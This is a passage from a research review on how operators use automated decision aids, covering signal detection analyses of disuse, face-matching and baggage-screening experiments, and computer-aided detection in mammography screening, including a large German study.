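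With the less accurate aids, students did about as well with four labels as with two. With the most accurate aid, which had a d′ of 2.56 alone, students using two labels did about 11% better than the aid, but those using four labels reached a d′ of only 1.87. The extra labels could not have harmed ideal users, who could have treated "warning" as "danger" and "possible safe" as "safe". The students must have used the labels badly, perhaps because the uncertain ones led them to doubt an aid that was usually right.

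The experiment had only six students in each group and 30 forbidden items per student for each type of label. Zhou also excluded one participant for performing worse than the aid, assuming he had misunderstood or disregarded the instructions. He might instead have been another person who overruled a better detector.

### Telling operators about the threshold

Operators can adjust to a threshold more easily if they know about it. Knocton and her colleagues asked 70 students to find mines in sonar images, half of which contained a mine. An aid drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. Each student used the aid at two thresholds. At one, it gave false alarms on 12% of the images without a mine and missed 22% of the mines. At the other, it gave false alarms on 24% and missed 10%. Its d′ was 2 and its accuracy was 83% at both thresholds.

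Before each session with the aid, the researchers told half of the students whether its false alarm rate was high or low, and explained that this rate affected how many mines it would detect. These students trusted the aid more than the others (p = 0.04). Their readiness to report a mine hardly changed with the aid's false alarm rate, with an average c of 1.12 at the lower rate and 1.09 at the higher one. Among uninformed students, c fell from 1.12 to 1.01, so they reported mines more readily when the aid's false alarm rate was higher.

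The informed students' response was more appropriate, because neither the frequency of mines nor the aid's accuracy differed between the sessions. An operator should compensate for a change in the aid's threshold instead of copying it. But the information did not improve their d′. Both groups were slightly less accurate with either version of the aid than in their second session without it, when they were right in 84% of cases.

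The instructions were also misleading. The researchers told the informed students that the aid would give false alarms in 24% or 12% of "the trials", but these were percentages of the trials without a mine. Only 12% or 6% of all trials had a false alarm. Students who took the instructions literally would have expected twice as many false alarms as they got, and might have trusted the aid even more if given the correct figures.

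Knocton and colleagues suggest that future research test the effect of giving operators the PPV. This would matter far more for rare events than in their experiment, where 13% to 21% of alerts were false. In the example with a 1% base rate, the lax aid has a false alarm rate of only 31%, but 97% of its alerts are false.

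## Why operators with aids do worse than the best combination

Operators with an accurate aid usually do better than they would alone, but often worse than the aid would alone. The main reason is *disuse*, giving an aid less weight than its accuracy warrants. Researchers measure the loss by comparing the d′ that operators achieve with the aid to the d′ that various rules for combining two judgements would produce.

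### Seven rules for combining two judgements

Bartlett and McCarley's 2017 benchmarking study used seven such rules. Two of them need an aid that reports the strength of its evidence as a number. Under *optimal weighting*, the operator weights the aid's evidence and their own in proportion to each one's d′, then adds the two. Under *uniform weighting*, the operator weights both equally.

The formulas for both rules come from the same calculation. Suppose each detector's evidence has a standard deviation of 1, and the operator and aid make independent errors. If the operator's evidence gets weight a and the aid's gets weight b, the signal and noise curves for the weighted sum are a × d′H + b × d′A apart, and each has a standard deviation of √(a² + b²). The joint d′ is the distance divided by the standard deviation. The joint d′ is greatest when a and b are proportional to d′H and d′A, which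 gives √(d′H² + d′A²). Equal weights give (d′H + d′A)/√2.

The other five rules need only a yes-or-no output:

- *Optimal contingent criterion:* the operator requires less evidence after an alert and more after silence, by exactly the right amounts.
- *Either detector:* the operator reports a signal if they or the aid detect one. A mirror-image rule requires both to agree on a signal.
- *Better detector:* the operator always obeys the aid if it has the higher d′, and otherwise ignores it.
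- *Probability matching:* when the two disagree, the operator defers to the aid as often as the aid is right, for example in 93% of disagreements with an aid that is 93% accurate.
- *Coin flip:* the operator defers in a random half of disagreements.

The table applies the rules to an operator with a d′ of 2 and an aid with a d′ of 3. Both are unbiased, and half of all cases are signals. The aid's hit rate is h, the unaided operator's is H, and r is the share of cases the aid gets right. The formulas for joint false alarm rates have the same form as those for joint hit rates.

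| Rule | Joint d′ or joint hit rate | d′ in the example | Errors per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | √(d′H² + d′A²) | 3.61 | 36 |
| Uniform weighting | (d′H + d′A)/√2 | 3.54 | 39 |
| Optimal contingent criterion | h × (H after an alert) + (1 − h) × (H after silence) | 3.27 | 51 |
| Either detector | 1 − (1 − H)(1 − h) | 3.09 | 113 |
| Better detector | the larger of d′H and d′A | 3.00 | 67 |
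| Probability matching | r × h + (1 − r) × H | 2.91 | 73 |
| Coin flip | ½h + ½H | 2.42 | 113 |

The operator alone would make 159 errors in the 1,000 cases. The operator and aid disagree in about 204 cases, and the aid is right in 148 of those. Always deferring to the aid when they disagree is therefore better than deferring 93% of the time and much better than flipping a coin, though even a coin flip leads to fewer errors than the operator would make alone. The contingent criterion does better still because the operator overrules the aid only when their own evidence is strong.

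The either-detector rule has a higher d′ than the aid alone but leads to many more errors. It misses only 1% of signals but gives false alarms on 21% of noise, and d′ does not reflect this strong bias. The ranking of the rules can also change with the operator's sensitivity. If the operator's d′ were 1, uniform weighting would give a d′ of only 2.83, less than the aid's 3, because the operator's poor evidence would count as much as the aid's.

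### An aid that is right 93% of the time

Bartlett and McCarley recruited 113 people for three experiments. Participants played geologists sorting a fictional mineral into two strains. Each sample was a square of blue and orange dots, in which each dot had a 52% chance of being the dominant colour. Participants judged 100 samples alone and 100 with an aid that had a d′ of 3, and learned after each one whether they had been right. The researchers told them truthfully that the aid was right 93% of the time, and said they could disagree with it.

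In the first and third experiments, the aid gave a colour and a number for the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14". In the second, it gave only the colour. Participants in the third also gained five points for each correct answer and lost five for each error.

| | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 40 | 37 | 36 |
| Gain in d′ with the aid | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
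| Shortfall from the optimal contingent criterion | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Shortfall from the better detector | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Shortfall from optimal weighting | 1.06 | not possible | 0.97 |

Participants were wrong about 16% of the time without the aid and 10% with it. If they had always copied the aid, they would have been wrong 7% of the time.

Neither colour was an alarm, and both kinds of error were equally bad. Disuse can therefore occur without irritation at false alarms or fear of misses. Participants also underused both outputs to a similar extent. The researchers estimated that they moved their criterion by 0.54 after one output and 0.60 after the other, about half of the ideal 1.19.

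These shifts are too small, but their average size does not explain the whole loss. By the contingent criterion formulas, a person with a d′ of 2.2 who consistently made half-sized shifts would reach a joint d′ of about 3.0, but participants reached only about 2.7. Some may have used the aid much less than average, or used it inconsistently from trial to trial.

Participants made little or no use of the aid's numerical ratings. Their gains were no greater with the ratings than without them, and the points scheme made no clear difference either. The ratings could have been very useful because, given how the researchers generated them, the aid had a 71% chance of being right at a rating of 0.3 and a 99.8% chance at 2.14. But the researchers told participants only that higher ratings were more likely to be correct. People might have used the same information better if it had been given as percentages.

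Of the seven rules, probability matching came closest to the participants' joint d′, overestimating it by 0.11 across the pooled experiments. Designers could therefore use it for a rough forecast, as Bartlett and McCarley suggest. However, it does not describe what participants did. Someone following the rule would overrule this aid in only about one trial in 100, whereas the participants' estimated criteria imply about nine in 100. They may have performed about as well as a probability matcher because they chose better cases to overrule.

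### Better aids and harder tasks

Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, tested aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. Only the two more accurate aids improved people's performance. But people came close to the best possible use of the 60% aid and fell far short with the other two. They seem to have used the 60% aid well only because the best strategy was to give it little weight.

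A person with one fixed habit would show a similar pattern. Suppose an operator with a d′ of 2 always moves the criterion by 0.5, whatever the aid. For unbiased aids and a base rate of 50%, the contingent criterion formulas give these results:

| Aid's accuracy | Ideal shift in c | Joint d′ with the ideal shift | Joint d′ with a shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 2.04 | 1.96 |
| 85% | 0.87 | 2.64 | 2.53 |
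| 96% | 1.59 | 3.66 | 2.86 |

Shifting too far for the 60% aid barely lowers the operator's performance, but shifting far too little for the 96% aid lowers it by 0.80. Real people give better aids more weight, but the increase is too small.

The same habit lowers performance more when the operator's own task is hard. With a 93% accurate aid, a shift of 0.5 leaves an operator whose d′ is 2 about 0.5 short of the best joint d′, and an operator whose d′ is 1 about 1.2 short. The second operator has poorer evidence and so should defer to the aid almost every time.

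*Leaving money on the table* tested both predictions with 127 people, who did a signal detection task with and without an aid. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty between participants. Aided performance was below the optimum throughout, and the shortfall was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. The researchers conclude that people don't increase their dependence on the aid enough when it improves or the task becomes harder.

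In Douer and Meyer's simulated factory, disuse was also greatest when a weak inspector had a strong aid. The table shows how far apart students' thresholds were after red and green lights.

| Inspector's d′ | Aid's d′ | Ideal distance | Observed distance | Ideal d′eff | Observed d′eff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
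| 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The weak inspectors gave the strong aid more weight than the weak one, but the distance between their thresholds rose by only 0.8 when it should have risen by 2.3. Their d′eff was 2.0, although they could have reached 2.3 by looking only at the lights.

Some of the losses in the table have causes other than disuse. Inspectors with a d′ of 2.3 gave the weak aid exactly the right weight on average and still did worse than 2.3. That figure measures how far apart the two groups of rectangles were, so it applies only to people who judge length perfectly and keep their thresholds constant. Bartlett and McCarley avoided this problem by calculating their benchmarks from each participant's measured performance alone.

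### Baggage screening and face matching

People do no better in more realistic tasks. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) had participants search coloured X-ray images of bags for a knife, with and without an aid that was right 93% of the time. Three experiments varied when the aid's judgement appeared, how certain participants could be about what the target looked like, and how often it was present. These changes made little difference. Performance was always closest to the coin flip rule, the least efficient of those tested, and was further from the optimum than in the earlier task with dots.

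People have even more reason to defer to an aid in face matching, because software is now much better at it than most of them. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, asked volunteers whether two photographs showed the same person. The volunteers judged 84 pairs alone and then another 84 with an aid. The researchers based the aid on a real facial recognition system, which had classified every pair correctly, and added errors on the pairs that were hardest for the system.

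In the first of their five experiments, the aid was right on 97.6% of pairs, for a d′ of 3.96, and the researchers told the volunteers so. The 53 volunteers with the aid improved from a d′ of 1.67 to 2.34, while a control group without it hardly changed. The aided group's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 83.5%.

That is worse than settling disagreements by coin flip, which gives an accuracy halfway between the person's and the aid's when signal and noise are equally common, in this case 86.5%. The volunteers' accuracy matched what they would have achieved by deferring to the aid at random in about 36% of disagreements. In a second experiment, the aid also gave a similarity score for each pair, and volunteers improved from 76.2% to 86.6%, almost exactly the coin flip level.

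The volunteers often overruled the aid when it was right, and they did not make up for this by catching its errors. In the first experiment, they were less accurate on the pairs the aid got wrong than in the unaided phase, by 5 percentage points for matching faces and 15 for different faces. These figures are rough because there were only four such pairs. A later experiment placed the aid's errors on pairs that people usually find easy, with unaided accuracy above 89%, but volunteers still often accepted the wrong answers.

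Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, reanalysed the data from all five experiments and found that performance was closest to what the least efficient rules for combining human and automated judgements would produce. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, found a similar result with different photographs and a different facial recognition system, which was right about 93% of the time. On average, people with the AI did no better than the AI alone, although some individuals did. Similarity scores improved performance slightly and made people more certain, but did not help them reject the AI's wrong predictions.

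Most of these participants were students or online volunteers. Professionals might use aids better, but they are not necessarily better at the task itself. Carragher and Hancock cite a test in which passport officers matched unfamiliar faces no better on average than untrained people. Individual officers scored between 57% and 95%. An officer who scores 57% should almost always defer to a good system, while one who scores 95% could improve the combined result.

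### Small adjustments or occasional obedience

An operator can underuse an aid in two ways. One is to shift the criterion in the direction the contingent criterion model recommends, but not far enough, which researchers call "sluggish" adjustment. The other is to obey the aid outright on some trials and ignore it on the rest. The coin flip and probability matching rules are examples of this *discrete deference*.

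The difference affects which outputs an operator overrules. With sluggish shifts, operators overrule the aid when their own evidence is strong, so they are more likely to catch an obvious error than a subtle one. Under discrete deference, the strength of their evidence does not affect whether they obey the aid.

Bartlett and McCarley fitted both accounts, sluggish shifts and discrete deference, to their data from the dot experiments and found that they fitted about equally well. They used an index of fit that penalises complex models. Lower scores are better, and a difference of 3 to 7 counts as considerable. Sluggish shifts scored 2375 and discrete deference 2374, while the either-detector rule (4120) and the better-detector rule (2652) did much worse. Bartlett and McCarley preferred sluggish shifts because discrete deference fitted well only if people's rates of obedience were spread evenly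 from 0% to 100%.

In a later test, *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection* (Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues, 2023), people judged from numerical readings whether a signal was present. In both experiments, the task was easier for some participants because their signal and noise readings were further apart. The best-fitting model was a mixture in which people choose at random on each trial between shifting their criterion and using discrete deference. If this is right, training people to make larger shifts would remove only part of the loss, because they would also have to shift consistently.

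An experiment on feedback gives some further support for inconsistency. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, asked 80 students to sort products by the length of a bar. Working alone, the students had a d′ of about 1.8. Half then worked with a strong aid (PPV and NPV both 90%) and half with a weak one (both 70%). Within each group, half learned after every decision whether they had been right. The table compares their compliance and reliance scores with the ideal shift, and their joint d′ with the level an ideal operator would reach.

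| | Compliance | Reliance | Ideal shift | Joint d′ | Ideal joint d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong aid, no feedback | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Strong aid, feedback | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Weak aid, no feedback | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Weak aid, feedback | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

Feedback brought students' average use of the strong aid close to the ideal, but joint d′ remained below both the optimum and the aid's own d′ of 2.6. The weak aid made students perform worse than they had alone. Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that the students overused it and should have ignored it. But the students' average shifts were about right or too small, and shifts of that size should have raised their d′ slightly.

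Discrete deference could explain this result. If a student with a d′ of 1.8 obeyed the weak aid on a random 30% of trials and ignored it on the rest, the average criterion would shift by about 0.5, which is the right amount, but the joint d′ would be only about 1.5. Fatigue could also explain it, since the students did 60 trials alone and 200 with the aid. Either way, someone can have the right compliance score and still use an aid poorly.

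Response times might help to separate the accounts. An operator who obeys the aid without examining the case should respond quickly however difficult the case is, while one who weighs the advice against the evidence should take longer when the two disagree. In *evidence accumulation* models, a person gathers evidence over time until the total for one answer reaches a threshold. An aid could lower the threshold for the answer it recommends, or its advice could add to the evidence for that answer. These models predict both the decision and how long it takes, whereas signal detection theory predicts only the decision. Strickland and colleagues have applied them to people who use an aid to judge whether aircraft are in conflict.

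### Why people give good aids too little weight

People may adjust their criteria too little in response to an aid for reasons that have little to do with machines. They also adjust too little when signals become rarer or errors have worse consequences, as Botzer's students did when they set their own alarm thresholds. Bartlett and McCarley point out that an aid's output is another reason to change the criterion, so the same tendency would produce disuse. One remedy is to have the aid combine more of the information. In *Decision support improves information integration and criterion placement*, people had to identify a signal from several readings when some kinds of signal were more common than others. An aid that combined the readings with the base rates moved their criteria toward the optimum.

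People seem to work better with each other than with an aid, so general caution may not fully explain the shortfall. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (McCarley, 2020) reports that people using an aid with a d′ of 3 were substantially less efficient than pairs of human collaborators. Two people can discuss a case and say how sure they are, which may help them more than a number on a screen.

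Overconfidence is a popular explanation. Douer and Meyer argue that their weak inspectors lost so much because they overestimated their own ability compared with the strong aid's. The inspectors' ratings only partly support this. On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated the strong aid's ability at 5.4 on average, and the weak inspectors rated their own at 4.5. The weak inspectors apparently knew that the aid was better, though perhaps not by how much.

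Wiczorek and Meyer tested the idea more directly and found little support for it. Students' confidence in their unaided decisions did not predict their compliance, their reliance or their joint d′. Their trust in the aid after training predicted reliance (r = 0.31) and joint d′ (r = 0.32), but not compliance. On average, students' confidence in themselves was about as high as their trust in the strong aid, although the aid was much more accurate than they were. This could come from too much confidence in themselves or too little trust in the aid.

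Operators could also fall short of the best combination because they misjudge their own ability, even if they are not overconfident in general. In the first face matching experiment, the weakest volunteers should have gained most from the aid, because anyone who deferred to it would have ended up near its level. Yet volunteers' unaided ability had no clear relation to how much they improved (r = −0.11), and those who most needed the aid did not use it noticeably more.

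Wiczorek and Meyer prefer an explanation based on responsibility. If the task belongs to the operator and the aid is only there to assist, people may feel they ought to contribute whether or not their contribution helps. They may also feel they ought to make some use of any assistant, even a poor one. Wiczorek and Meyer compare this with a study of advice between people, in which experts accepted about 20% of the advice they got from novices, and novices accepted no more than 40% of the advice they were given.

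Douer and Meyer measured how much people contributed to the decisions as the share of the uncertainty about a person's decisions that remains after the aid's output is known. It is 0% for someone who always obeys the aid and 100% for someone whose decisions are unrelated to its output. Weak inspectors with the strong aid scored 46%, when the ideal was 12%. Strong inspectors with the weak aid scored 85%, close to the ideal of 87%.

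The instructions in these experiments may have encouraged people to contribute. Bartlett and McCarley told participants to use their own best judgement, and Carragher and Hancock told volunteers to correct the aid when they thought it was wrong. A person who agreed with the aid on all 84 pairs might have felt they were not doing the task. The responsibility account is plausible but largely untested, because none of these experiments varied who was responsible for the decision.

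Bartlett and McCarley suggest that participants ignored the strength ratings because remembering and using a number on every trial takes work. They doubt that participants struggled to work out the right weights, since equal weights would have done nearly as well as optimal ones. Obeying the aid when its number was high and otherwise following one's own judgement would have been even simpler. Saving effort is a good explanation for why participants ignored the ratings, but it doesn't explain other results well, such as their tendency to obey the aid too little. The easiest strategy was to copy the aid without looking at the dots, and it would have earned more points than participants got. People who wanted only to avoid effort would therefore have obeyed the aid too much.

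Feedback helped in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, which suggests that some people underuse an aid because they do not know how good it is. But feedback did not fully solve the problem in the dot experiments, where participants learned the right answer after every trial and still did worse than the aid. Feedback on operators' own decisions also shows them only indirectly what would have happened if they had obeyed the aid. A running comparison of the operator's score with the aid's might be more persuasive, but none of these experiments tested one.

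### The 70% rule and what a single percentage hides

Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined the results of earlier experiments and estimated that people tended to do worse with an aid than without one when the aid was right less than about 70% of the time. For years, this figure gave designers a simple guide to whether an aid was good enough. It is a useful summary of those experiments, but not a general threshold.

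How accurate an aid must be to help depends on the operator. In Douer and Meyer's factory, the weaker aid was right 69% of the time. Inspectors whose own d′ was 1 reached 1.1 with it, but those whose own d′ was 2.3 fell to 2.1. Wiczorek and Meyer's aid was right 70% of the time and made fairly capable students perform worse. Bartlett and McCarley's aid was right 60% of the time and did not improve performance, but people used it almost as well as possible.

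The percentage of trials in which an aid is right also does not distinguish false alarms from misses. In the tracking experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, the false-alarm-prone aid and the miss-prone aid were both right in 60% of trials, but students responded to them very differently.

Telling people how often an aid is right may not even help them use it. In their first experiment, Kokje and colleagues told 94 students that an AI was right 95% of the time, that it was right 70% of the time, or nothing about its accuracy. All the students used the same AI, which was right about 93% of the time. They improved most when they were given no figure. The reason is unclear, but even a figure of 95% may draw attention to the AI's errors.

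A single accuracy percentage is even more misleading when events are rare. At a base rate of 1%, the aid from the dot experiments would still be right 93% of the time, but its PPV would be only 12%. A device that never gave an alert would be right 99% of the time but would miss every event.

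## AI that flags findings in medical images and patient records

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks places in a medical image that may show disease. Much of the research on it concerns mammograms, or breast X-rays. A radiologist or other trained reader examines the image and the marks, then decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. A reader who recalls a healthy woman because of a false mark has complied too much, and one who misses a cancer because the software didn't mark it has relied too much.

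Researchers cannot tell from a single error whether the software's mark, or the lack of one, influenced the reader. They therefore compare readers' errors with and without the software, separately for the findings it marked and those it did not.

### Cancers that the software did not mark

In a British trial of ImageChecker, a computer-aided detection product, 50 readers judged 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, once with the software and once without. On average, the software did not significantly change the share of cancers or the share of healthy women they recalled.

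The software had missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers, too few to show how readers respond to its misses. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore assembled 60 new cases for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). Thirty were cancers, and the software had missed 20 of them, either leaving the image blank or marking only the wrong places. Twenty readers from the trial judged the new cases with the software and recalled only 52% of the cancers. To find out whether the cases were simply hard, the team asked 19 other readers to judge them without the software. These readers found significantly more cancers, and the difference was largest for those the software had missed.

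The team did not assign readers to the two groups at random, so the groups may have differed in skill. But 12 of the 20 readers with the software were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it, so if either group was better qualified, it was probably the one that did worse. The design also made reliance unusually harmful. The readers knew from the trial that the software marked most cancers, and the team chose the new cases so that the readers would not notice how many more it now missed. A level of reliance that had been reasonable in the trial was therefore too high for these cases.

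The medical magazine Patient Care reported a similar pattern from another study. For visible masses that the software marked, doctors found 82.7% of the cancers without its help and 83.1% with it. For masses that it did not mark, they found 37.4% without its help and only 30.1% with it. At these rates, the software would help doctors find more cancers only if it marked more than about 95% of them.

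The unaided figures also show that the software and the doctors tended to miss the same cancers. Doctors were therefore least able to catch the cancers that the software missed.

### Why an unmarked image can act as an all-clear

The designers of CAD software for mammograms intended its marks as reminders to look at a place. They did not intend the absence of a mark as a sign of health, but readers can still learn to treat it that way. In one early evaluation, ImageChecker marked about 90% of cancers, but it made about two marks per case. As with any alarm that alerts readily, its silence is more informative than its alerts, so a reader can soundly conclude that an unmarked area is probably healthy.

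Alberdi and colleagues (2009) describe several ways in which the absence of a mark from the software can lead a reader to miss a cancer. The reader may search unmarked areas less thoroughly, or may search them just as well but demand stronger evidence before recalling a woman whose images have no marks. A reader may even decide on a recall and then reverse the decision after seeing that the software has marked nothing, although the software's instructions forbade this.

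Designers could require readers to record a provisional decision before they see the software's marks, which might discourage careless searches. But a reader with a mild suspicion might still write "no recall" and wait to see whether the software marked anything.

A screening clinic can recall only so many women, and the marks lead to extra recalls, so readers may demand more evidence for unmarked findings to keep the total down. This can be a sensible response. Readers may then find more cancers overall while missing some they would have found without the marks.

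False marks can also cause readers to miss findings even when they aren't relying on the software. Readers spend time working out why each mark is there, which leaves less time for the rest of the image. If a correct mark appears among several obviously false ones, they may dismiss them all. Alberdi and colleagues therefore object to attributing these errors to complacency, and report that the errors occurred even among readers who said they distrusted the software.

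### Different effects on different readers

The average result of the British trial concealed opposite effects. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, reanalysed the trial's data by each cancer's difficulty and each reader's skill without the software. They measured difficulty as the share of readers who missed the cancer unaided, and skill as the reader's hit rate minus their false alarm rate.

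The software raised the probability of a recall by an estimated 1.6 percentage points when the 44 less skilled readers examined the 45 easier cancers, or about 32 more detections in 1,980 readings. It lowered the probability by an estimated 14.5 points when the six most skilled readers examined the 15 hardest cancers, or about 13 fewer detections in 90 readings.

The software had marked most of the easier cancers, so weaker readers gained from its correct alerts. The best readers could find some of the hard cancers alone, so they had more to lose when the software failed to mark them. Povyakalo and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory, and they set the group boundaries after seeing the data. People who do best in one session also tend to do slightly worse in the next by chance. The team thought this had little effect on the results, but six readers are too few to be sure.

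### How rare cancers change the reader's own criterion

Fewer than 1% of screening mammograms show a cancer, and people often miss things they seldom see. Kunar describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Trained readers also missed 30% of known cancers when researchers slipped the mammograms into a clinic's normal work.

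People stop searching sooner and adopt a stricter criterion when targets are rare. If the costs of errors stay the same, a stricter criterion is a change in the right direction, because by the formula β* = U × (1 − p)/p, the best β is 99 times as high at a base rate of 1% as at 50%. But in cancer screening, a missed cancer is much worse than a needless recall. If it is 99 times as bad, the best β at a base rate of 1% is 1, the same as for equally common events with equal costs. A reader who becomes stricter only because cancers are rare will then miss too many of them.

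A second reader can offset the problem. In earlier work by Kunar and colleagues, pairs who searched a mammogram together in one room were better than individuals at telling mammograms with cancer from those without. When two people searched separately, their combined decisions instead shifted less toward a strict criterion, meaning a reluctance to report cancer.

An aid's alert should also lower the criterion, but its silence raises it further. In Kunar's low-prevalence experiments, the software marked 80% of the images with a cancer and 25% of those without. A mark therefore raised the probability of cancer from 10% to 26%, and the absence of a mark lowered it to 3%. The marks were less helpful for locating a cancer, since only 60 of the 305 marks in each condition were on one.

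An aid can improve detection of rare targets without making people more efficient. In *Exploring the Performance Consequences of Target Prevalence and Ecological Display Designs*, Kneeland, Houpt and Bennett had people make quick judgements with an automated aid when targets were common or rare. Their d′ improved, but they worked less efficiently once speed was taken into account. The results also depended heavily on which display people used first.

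### Marks shown automatically, on request or after a first search

Kunar tested whether changing when the marks appeared could reduce excess reliance. Her first experiment compared marks that appeared automatically with the mammogram with marks that volunteers could ask to see after giving an answer. In her second experiment, she compared automatic marks with marks that always appeared after volunteers gave a first answer, and volunteers could then change that answer.

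| | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: automatic | 26% | 30% |
| First experiment: on request | 32% | 17% |
| Second experiment: automatic | 29% | No clear difference |
| Second experiment: always after a first answer | 21% | No clear difference |

Volunteers asked for the marks on only 34% of images, and asked no more often when a cancer was present than when there was none. They therefore lost much of the benefit of correct marks, but false marks also misled them less often. When they asked for the marks, they missed about as many cancers as when the marks appeared automatically.

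Volunteers missed cancers least often when the marks appeared after a first search. The advantage came from images where the software had marked the wrong place. Volunteers gave their second answers too quickly to have searched thoroughly again, so Kunar thinks they probably took the mark as a sign that they had missed a cancer. They did not have to say where the cancer was, so an answer of "present" counted as correct even if they had the wrong place in mind. When the software marked the cancer correctly, however, volunteers missed 11% of cancers if the marks appeared after a first search, compared with 6% if the marks were automatic. An aid that almost always marked cancers correctly might therefore work better with automatic marks.

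Signal detection theory does not explain these results neatly. Average sensitivity (d′) did not differ between automatic marks and either alternative. The criterion c was slightly higher with automatic marks in both experiments, mainly on images with a misplaced mark. A higher c should produce more misses and fewer false alarms, but in the first experiment automatic marks led to the reverse. Kunar calls the pattern in the second experiment puzzling.

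She also calculated d′ and c separately for correct marks, wrong marks and no marks. Volunteers had the highest d′ and the lowest c with correct marks, and the highest c with no marks. The difference between marked and unmarked images fits the contingent criterion model. The difference between correct and wrong marks is harder to interpret, because volunteers did not know which marks were right and so could not deliberately use a different criterion for each.

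The volunteers were students who had learned to recognise tumours shortly before the experiment, and Kunar made all the cancer images from four tumours. In the first experiment, she excluded one person and 14% of the remaining data, mostly because responses were implausibly fast.

*Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (2013) found, by contrast, that marks on request helped readers. Their accuracy score rose from 0.57 without help to 0.62 when they could check a location with the software, but did not change when marks appeared automatically. Kunar points out that cancers were common in that study. Its readers may also have used the software more often than her volunteers did.

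Telling people how accurate the software is may not help either, as in the face matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions*, Kunar, Montana and Watson found in 2024 that this information made people worse at detecting cancer, which they attributed to people relying too much on the AI.

### Warnings and normal tags in German breast screening

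The largest body of evidence on both responses comes from routine care. In the PRAIM study, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*) followed about 462,000 women at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either found it suspicious, they discussed it with a senior colleague at a consensus conference, which decided whether to recall the woman.

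Radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use viewing software with AI. The AI tagged the least suspicious examinations, nearly 60%, as "normal" in the worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed a warning only if a radiologist had just judged the examination unsuspicious. The warning showed the suspicious region and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The remaining examinations got neither the tag nor the warning.

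This design makes compliance easy to measure. A radiologist who finds the cancer unaided never sees the warning, so every accepted warning has changed a decision.

At least one radiologist read the mammograms of 260,739 women with the AI. The AI selected 3,959 of these examinations for a warning and displayed the warning for 2,233. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the displayed warnings, or 48%. The consensus conferences then recalled 541 of the women, 204 of whom had cancer.

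At least 9% of the displayed warnings were therefore correct, about 14 times the overall rate of cancer in this group. Of the women recalled after an accepted warning, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the group.

Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have gone undetected. That claim may be slightly too strong, because the second radiologist could have found some of them. Some radiologists may also have searched less carefully because they knew a warning would follow, as Du-Crow and colleagues observed with earlier software.

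Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 rejected warnings. If radiologists had accepted warnings at random, the rejected ones would have included about 219 cancers, but they probably chose much better than that. About 5% of all examinations that went to a consensus conference in the AI group proved to be cancer. By the programme's own standard, then, the radiologists rejected too many warnings if more than about 60 of the rejected ones were correct. The team plans to check after two to three years of follow-up.

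### How radiologists treated examinations tagged normal

The normal tag is an explicit all-clear, which radiologists could still overrule. The table compares examinations that the AI classified as normal in the two groups. Radiologists in the second group read them without the AI software.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations classified as normal | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
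| Women recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Biopsies per 10,000 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Radiologists with the AI found 20 cancers in these examinations, compared with about 36 expected at the other group's rate. This difference would be expected if the tag made them search less carefully, but chance could just barely produce one this large. The groups were also not randomized, so their examinations may have differed.

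The other rows do not suggest that radiologists deferred to the tag. Radiologists with the AI sent just as many of these examinations to a conference as those without it, and the conferences recalled slightly more of the women. If the tag had only raised the radiologists' criterion, both figures should have been lower.

Reading times are also ambiguous. The median was 16 seconds for examinations tagged normal, 30 seconds for those with no message and 99 seconds for those selected for a warning. Normal mammograms are probably quicker to read anyway, and the team could not measure how long reading takes without the AI. The 99 seconds include time spent reconsidering after a warning, which is part of compliance.

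Some reliance on the tag would be reasonable. Radiologists in the two groups together found only 45 cancers among 262,055 examinations classified as normal, or about one in 5,800, although the true rate would be higher if everyone missed some cancers. In the AI group, they recalled 1,905 women after such examinations and found 20 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, close to the 17.6% they estimated for actual practice. The recall rate would have been 15% lower than without AI, instead of 2.5% lower.

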